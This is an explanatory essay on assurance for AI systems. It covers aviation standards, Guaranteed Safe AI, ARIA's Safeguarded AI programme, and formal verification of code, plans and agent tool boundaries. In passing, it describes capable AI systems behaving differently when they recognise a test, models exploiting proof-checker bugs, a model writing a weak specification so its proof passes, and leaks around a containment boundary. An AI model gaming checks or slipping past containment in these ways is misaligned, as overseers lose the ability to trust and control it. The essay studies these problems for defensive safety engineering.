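Most of the rules on acceptable evidence are still in draft. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that in November 2025 EASA opened its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, for three months of comments. EASA presents the proposal as a response to the European Union's AI Act and as a basis for later using AI in other parts of aviation. It contains general specifications, which a second proposal is meant to connect to the existing rules for aircraft, crews and air traffic control. EASA told Halldale that it will initially limit how critical an AI system may be, and that learning during operation is not permitted. Developers have to retrain offline and introduce the new model through a documented change.

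EASA also publishes guidance as concept papers. The second issue, from March 2024, covers Levels 1 and 2. In June 2026, EASA (2026) proposed a third issue, which adds Level 3 and further techniques such as reinforcement learning. EASA accepted comments on the proposal until 12 August.

SAE's first ballot on the joint standard produced about 1,800 comments. In August 2025 the committee aimed to publish the standard in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), which appeared that month, still lists it as under development. The first issue excludes human factors and information security, for which the committee has set up separate groups. A second issue is to cover more kinds of learning.

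| Document | Status in October 2026 | What developers verify | Evidence | When failure would be worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Draft | The learned component and its data processing, against system requirements | Controlled development and measured performance | More demanding objectives up to level C, then excluded |
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | Proposed, with a second part to follow | The AI-based system within its operational domain | Risk assessment, representative data, robustness tests, monitoring | Demands rise with harm and with authority |
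| ISO/PAS 8800, ISO/IEC 24029, ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published | Properties of the network that follow from a risk analysis | Formal methods among others | Formal methods recommended for high-risk systems |
| IEC 61511 | In use | Conventional safety systems | No provision for neural networks | Not applicable to networks |

EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the web page of its half of the committee, gives 31 December 2026 as the target date for ED-324.

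### Factories and roads

The last two rows of the table follow the account of Fink and colleagues. IEC 61511 is the functional safety standard for the process industry, which includes chemical plants and refineries. It covers safety instrumented systems, the separate systems that bring a plant to a safe state when something goes wrong. The standard neither addresses nor bans the use of neural networks in these systems, so an engineer who wanted a network to trigger an emergency shutdown would have no accepted list of evidence to work through.

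Engineers can still use a network for ordinary control, as CERN is exploring for its cooling tower, and leave protection to a conventional shutdown system. The standard doesn't mention guards, but it in effect encourages engineers to use the shutdown system as one. If the network commands a dangerous temperature, the shutdown system responds to readings from its own thermometer, and the safety argument doesn't rely on the network.

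The other three documents do address machine learning. ISO/PAS 8800 covers road vehicles, ISO/IEC 24029 the robustness of neural networks, and ISO/IEC TR 5469 AI and functional safety in general. Fink and colleagues report that all three recommend formal methods for high-risk systems. Formal methods are easier to apply to the cooling tower's controller than to a pedestrian detector, which could do far more harm. A car company that follows this advice could prove properties of the braking controller and the guard, but would still need scenario tests for the detector.

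Goodloe also mentions UL 4600, a standard for evaluating the safety of autonomous products. He thinks several efforts, including this one and the joint aviation committee's, still face significant technical barriers.

### Licences and explanations as evidence

Some engineers have proposed licensing networks as authorities license pilots and drivers, since a network often replaces a person. The network would have to pass an examination of the required skills. Goodloe finds the idea reasonable but incomplete. Licensing rules for people often include a minimum age and sometimes years of apprenticeship, during which instructors remove candidates who cannot cope with chaotic situations. An examiner can also assume that a human candidate who avoids one pedestrian will avoid another in a different coat. Nobody has worked out what would replace these safeguards for a network.

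EASA and the pilots' association ask for explanations of what a system does. Goodloe distinguishes three uses of explanations and doubts that any of them contributes much to assurance. A flight recorder for the network would help investigators after an accident. Technical details help developers find faults. Explanations for users could increase their trust, but current ones are too technical for most people, and users can trust a system that is not trustworthy.

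His objection is strong if the explanation is supposed to show that the network is safe, but EASA also intends explanations to help the pilots. If the pilots are the safeguard, they need to know when the landing aid is outside its limits, and a display that reads "runway markings not visible" may help them take over in time. An authority can test this by giving pilots faulty guidance in a simulator, with and without the display, and counting how many notice. The result is evidence about the pilots and the display, but it doesn't measure the network's own error rate.

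### Whether a good process limits the failure rate

The main criticism of standards like ED-324 is that a manufacturer can satisfy them without showing how often the system will fail. Careful data collection makes an omission less likely, but nobody can calculate a failure rate just from knowing that it was done. Two companies could follow the same process, keep equally good records and end up with networks that fail at very different rates.

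Conventional software standards have the same gap, and civil aviation, which uses such standards, has an excellent safety record. But aviation's process includes testing software against a precise specification, with a meaningful measure of coverage, and most learned components have neither.

The committee replies that its standard does not rest on process alone. The slides describe safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". On this view, the requirement sets the acceptable error rate, testing shows whether the network meets it, and the process makes the test result credible, for example by keeping test images out of the training data. Suppose the landing aid is allowed to mislocate the runway in at most one of every 1,000 low-sun approaches. If it makes no such error in 3,000 independent low-sun approaches, the authority has a statistical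 upper bound on the error rate to compare with that limit.

This reply is sound as long as the requirements contain such numbers and the test conditions match those in service. It fits less well with another statement on the slides, that a deployed model is software and is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. A landing aid that mislocates the runway once in 1,000 approaches is correct by that requirement, so nobody will remove its errors. A safety assessment that assumed the approved network always works would leave them out. The assessment has to include the permitted error rate and show that the pilots or a guard can deal with the errors.

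The ceiling at level C, the ban on learning in service and the cautious pace limit the harm from failures, rather than their rate, if the evidence turns out to be wrong. They also delay systems that might save lives. EASA points out that some applications reduce existing risks in ways that conventional methods can't, so refusing approval would leave those risks in place.

Goodloe would begin with functions that engineers already know how to specify. A network that manages an aircraft's fuel may need much less computing power than the conventional program it replaces, and engineers can test it against the same requirements. Collision avoidance is similar. For perception, he hopes to use topological data analysis, a branch of mathematics for finding the shape of a data set that persists despite noise. Features that hold throughout the data could serve as a specification for the network. Goodloe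 regards this as basic research that will take some time to reach industry.

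## Whether the same practices reach general-purpose models

Goodloe's advice to begin with functions that engineers know how to specify excludes most current uses of AI. A large language model, a neural network trained to continue text, may both draft contracts and reconfigure servers. Its developers don't know where customers will use it, so they cannot analyse the hazards of each use. Proofs about the network itself are also infeasible, since verification is still difficult for transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters and leading language models have many billions.

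### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, nevertheless propose to verify the most capable AI systems. Seshia and Wing are among the 17 authors, and the proposal resembles the scheme of system, environment and property. It has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
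- A verifier produces a certificate, which other people can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The certificate may contain a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm. The world model has to cover every effect that matters to the specification and represent uncertainty, including uncertainty that nobody can assign a probability to. For example, it can list several things a person might do, and the verifier must then show that the system is safe in every case.

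An output reaches the world only if the verifier approves it, so nobody has to understand the AI system. The verifier therefore works much like a runtime guard. Dalrymple and colleagues also want a monitor that compares the world model with what happens, and a trustworthy backup in case the two don't match. They doubt that testing alone is enough for very capable systems, because such a system might recognise a test and behave differently during it.

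They rank the possible versions of each part by how much safety it would provide:

| Part | A weak version | A strong version |
|---|---|---|
| World model | A simulator learned from data that nobody can inspect | A model proved to be a sound simplification of physical laws |
| Safety specification | Ordinary language, interpreted by another AI system | Formal properties, written by hand, that cover safety comprehensively |
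| Verifier | Ad hoc testing | A proven limit on the probability of failure |

The guarantee depends on the world model. Suppose the verifier proves that a system is safe for n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that the system is then safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is one in 1,000, this is only 37 percent after 1,000 steps. To reach 99.9 percent, ε would have to be about one in a million. By the 3/p rule, engineers would need to see the model get about three million steps right in a row to support that figure, so they would again have to rely on testing, this time of the model.

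### The British programme

The largest attempt to apply these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. ARIA originally planned to build a "gatekeeper" that would check an AI system's outputs against a world model, and to test it in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. Nine teams were working on applications by April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

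ARIA has since changed much of the plan. In November 2025 it dropped an £18 million strand to develop the machine learning for the gatekeeper. Dalrymple, then the programme director, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he had come to expect ordinary frontier models to gain many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA later cancelled the second phase of applications to physical systems, though the first-phase projects continue. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme thesis of May 2026, Ammann adds that the plan also changed because international agreement to use powerful AI only behind gatekeepers had become less likely.

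Ammann has replaced Dalrymple as director, and the programme now focuses on cybersecurity and on tools for writing and checking proofs. ARIA lists 22 theory projects, whose researchers are defining languages for world models, specifications and certificates. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* also describes eight newer projects, which share £22 million and will test whether AI can help prove properties of production software and hardware. They range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. The teams work in eight-week cycles, and an independent group attacks what they build.

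The cancelled phase would have tested the gatekeeper on real physical systems, so the gatekeeper remains largely untested. ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress, not to a failed experiment. Still, the programme has moved from physical systems, whose surroundings are hard to model, to software, where modelling them is much easier.

### Modelling the physical world

Critics of Guaranteed Safe AI object that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world where harm happens. Engineers formally checked the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars for faults in the code, but they did not prove that the rover would land safely. No car comes with a proof that it will never crash. Proving safety is even harder when it depends on biology. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of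 them far more complicated.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate this objection and give three replies. A world model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee accordingly. Every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Finally, an AI system that could reliably carry out a dangerous plan would have to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible.

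The second reply is right, but it doesn't show that anyone can build the model. The third is weaker than it looks. A safety guarantee requires a model good enough to rule out every harmful plan, but an AI system could find one that works using a much less complete model.

Defenders also say the critics have attacked a harder goal than the one intended. Dalrymple and colleagues do mention a narrow goal, a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Such a machine needs no model of the human body. It could store a list of dangerous genomes and refuse any order that shares a run of 50 letters with one of them. Applying this rule only requires comparing two texts, so engineers could prove that the program enforces it.

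But the same paper describes a much broader goal, an AI system that verifies for any sequence that the risk of harmful uses stays below a set limit. Its world model would have to relate molecular structure to disease, and the critics are right that nobody can build such a model soon. The narrow machine is feasible, but it would miss a new pathogen not on the list. A customer could also evade it by ordering pieces shorter than 50 letters and joining them, or by changing letters without changing the resulting proteins.

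### Obtaining the initial data

Even with a perfect model of physics, predicting events requires data about their starting conditions. Google researchers who mapped a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Critics conclude that no one will have the data to predict in detail how a substance or a message affects a person.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept part of this. A molecule's toxicity depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone. They propose inferring such facts from observations and treating the remaining uncertainty conservatively, but they give no worked method for doing so.

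The defence is better where a single limit can replace the detailed data. The insulin-pump proof, for example, needed only a few measurements and an upper limit on the patient's sensitivity to insulin, not a map of the patient's cells. Someone still has to establish that limit. The DNA synthesiser needs even less, because its program only compares the order with the list.

### Matching the proof to the machine

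Critics also ask how a buyer can know that a synthesiser matches the one in the proof, since it might have a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door. People who use a chatbot over the internet cannot inspect the machine it runs on.

Dalrymple and colleagues propose building machines from simple hardware modules that have their own proofs and reveal tampering. The synthesiser, for example, could use a secret key to sign a statement identifying the software it is running. If someone opened the case, the hardware would erase the key so that the machine could no longer sign. Buyers would have to trust the manufacturer and the tamper sensor, but would not have to examine every circuit. Ammann treats the problem as open. She writes that people who did not produce a proof need good reason to believe it applies to the system in question, and suggests that cryptography and supply-chain security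 could help.

Another approach attaches the proof to the output instead of the machine. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) proposes that an AI agent, a system that takes actions through software tools, send a short certificate with each action it proposes, showing that the action satisfies an agreed rule. The recipient can check the certificate without repeating the agent's computation, seeing all its private data, or knowing how the agent works. This works well for a bank transfer that must stay below a limit, but for a DNA order the recipient still has to trust the machine that makes the DNA.

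### Steps that the proposal leaves out

Bloomfield and Rushby call proposals for Guaranteed Safe AI "speculative" because they think nobody can yet understand an AI system's context and requirements well enough to avoid faults by design. Guaranteed Safe AI does not require anyone to understand the AI system itself, so this judgement applies mainly to the world model and the specification.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, prefer the proposal to the safety frameworks of AI companies, which they find rely on weak methods such as having testers try to provoke bad behaviour. But of the eight steps they count in conventional safety engineering, they find only three in the proposal: describing the environment, writing safety requirements and verifying the system. The missing steps include the three they consider most difficult and most likely to fail: hazard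 analysis, checking that the requirements deal with every hazard, and the overall safety case.

Their evidence comes from aviation. They report that investigators have traced every accident of a modern aircraft to the requirements, and none to a failure of verification. Before the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, its designers had not dealt with the danger from a single faulty sensor, so a proof that the software met its requirements would not have prevented the crashes.

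Dalrymple and colleagues want the public to help decide which risks are acceptable, and they want outsiders to audit the specification. An auditor might notice a missing hazard, but the proposal does not include a procedure for finding missing hazards.

### Code written by a language model

Engineers who cannot verify a language model can still verify some of what it produces. Code is best suited to this because it has an exact meaning and interacts mostly with other software. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of translating a program from one programming language to another. The specification requires the new program to behave like the old one and to be free of certain security faults. The world model describes only which inputs the program may receive and what an attacker can do.

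Recent results are encouraging. Ammann's letter *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026) reports a 2025 benchmark in which ordinary AI models had to write code for more than 12,000 specifications and prove that it met them. They succeeded on 82 percent of the tasks in one proof language, 44 percent in a second and 27 percent in a third.

In another case she describes, the team that develops the proof language Lean used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib, a widely used compression library. They proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. The theorem doesn't show that files become smaller, because a program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy it. It also doesn't cover malicious files that the compressor never produced. Engineers who care about either would need to prove a further property.

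Researchers also hope to turn parts of a learned component into ordinary code and verify that code. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives the analogy of a physicist who could write down an algorithm for steering a rocket but not the one they use to recognise their mother. The method may therefore suit controllers better than pedestrian detectors.

### Plans and permissions

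A language model can also write a plan in a formal language that lists what each action requires and what it changes. Suppose an operator at a chemical plant asks a model for a plan to clean a tank. The property is that nobody opens the hatch while the tank is under pressure. The checker starts from the tank's present state and applies the actions one at a time:

1. "Close the inlet" stops more gas from entering.
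2. "Vent the tank" brings the pressure down to that of the room.
3. "Open the hatch" requires that pressure, so the checker accepts it.

If the model's plan leaves out venting the tank, the checker rejects it at the last step. But if the vent is blocked, the tank stays under pressure even though the plan passed. The model may also misinterpret the operator's request and write a correct plan for the wrong tank.

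An agent's tool permissions are a third target. Suppose a company's agent can read files and send messages, but must never write to anyone outside the company after reading a confidential file. A small program between the model and its tools records whether the agent has read such a file and, once it has, blocks all outside messages. We can prove by induction that the agent never breaks the rule. At the start, the agent has sent nothing, so it has not broken the rule. After that, only an outside message sent after reading a confidential file could break the rule, and the program blocks every such message.

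*Containment Verification* (2026) proves boundaries of this general kind in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The proof covers any action the model might propose, so it does not depend on the model's training or instructions. As with the Simplex design, the company can replace the model and keep the proof. The paper lists what engineers still have to trust, including the policy, the Dafny verifier and compiler, and a small piece of connecting code.

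They also have to trust that every effect on the outside world passes through the boundary. If the agent can save text in a folder that outsiders can read, and nobody has counted this as sending a message, confidential text can leak without contradicting the proof. The boundary also doesn't prevent harmful content in permitted messages. An agent allowed to write to colleagues can still give them bad medical advice, which nobody has defined formally.

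### What AI-written proofs change

Before AI could help, such proofs took a lot of work. Ammann's letter says that verifying the 9,300 lines of code in seL4, the small core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years. At that rate, about 340 lines per person per year, a million lines would take 2,900 person-years, and probably more in practice, because the effort has tended to grow faster than the program.

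The effort can be worthwhile. From 2012 to 2017, an American defence programme produced verified flight-control software that expert attackers could not break, including software for a crewed helicopter.

AI can reduce the work of verification because a proof is hard to find but easy to check. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) treats finding a safety proof as a search for one object that a verifier will accept. A model that fails nine times out of ten is still useful, since the checker rejects the failures and each one wastes only computing time. Dalrymple and colleagues note that people can write a checker in a few hundred lines of code. The model could also repair the proofs whenever the program changes, which would remove one of the main burdens of keeping software verified.

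However, the checker must be sound. Models trained on its results may learn to exploit its bugs, just as they learn to pass tests without doing the task. Dalrymple expects a proof checker to be much harder to exploit than tests, because a proof must cover every case. Ammann suggests that researchers should also verify proof checkers.

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that no fixed verifier can certify every acceptable behaviour once behaviours become complex enough, and recommends a separate proof for each one. This limit matters less in practice because a gatekeeper can refuse any behaviour it cannot prove safe. The system then becomes less useful but not more dangerous, provided that refusing is itself safe.

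The safety benefit of cheaper proofs depends on why a system fails now. If Bloomfield and Rushby are right about aviation, cheaper proofs would have prevented few aircraft accidents, because that industry already pays for thorough verification. Ordinary software is different. Ammann reports that AI models recently found a fault in the Linux operating system that had gone unnoticed since 2003, and one in OpenBSD that had survived for 27 years. For many security faults, people agree on what to prove, such as that a program never writes outside its own memory, and the cost of proof was a major obstacle.

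In other cases, engineers still have to choose which property to verify. Suppose a model has to write a program that sorts a list, and the specification requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list would pass. If the same model writes the program, the specification and the proof, it may produce a specification this weak because it is easy to prove, and the checker will accept the result.

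AI can help people notice such mistakes. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that it propose specifications and look for cases in which two of them differ. For the list 3, 1, one specification might accept the empty list as output, while a second that also requires the output to contain the same numbers as the input would reject it. But a person has to say which specification they meant. Ammann expects that as proofs become plentiful, more will depend on the specifications and assumptions, so people need to concentrate on auditing those.

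The accuracy of the environment model also remains an open problem, because no proof can establish it. Even if AI writes correct proofs about a braking car, engineers still have to measure the road's grip.
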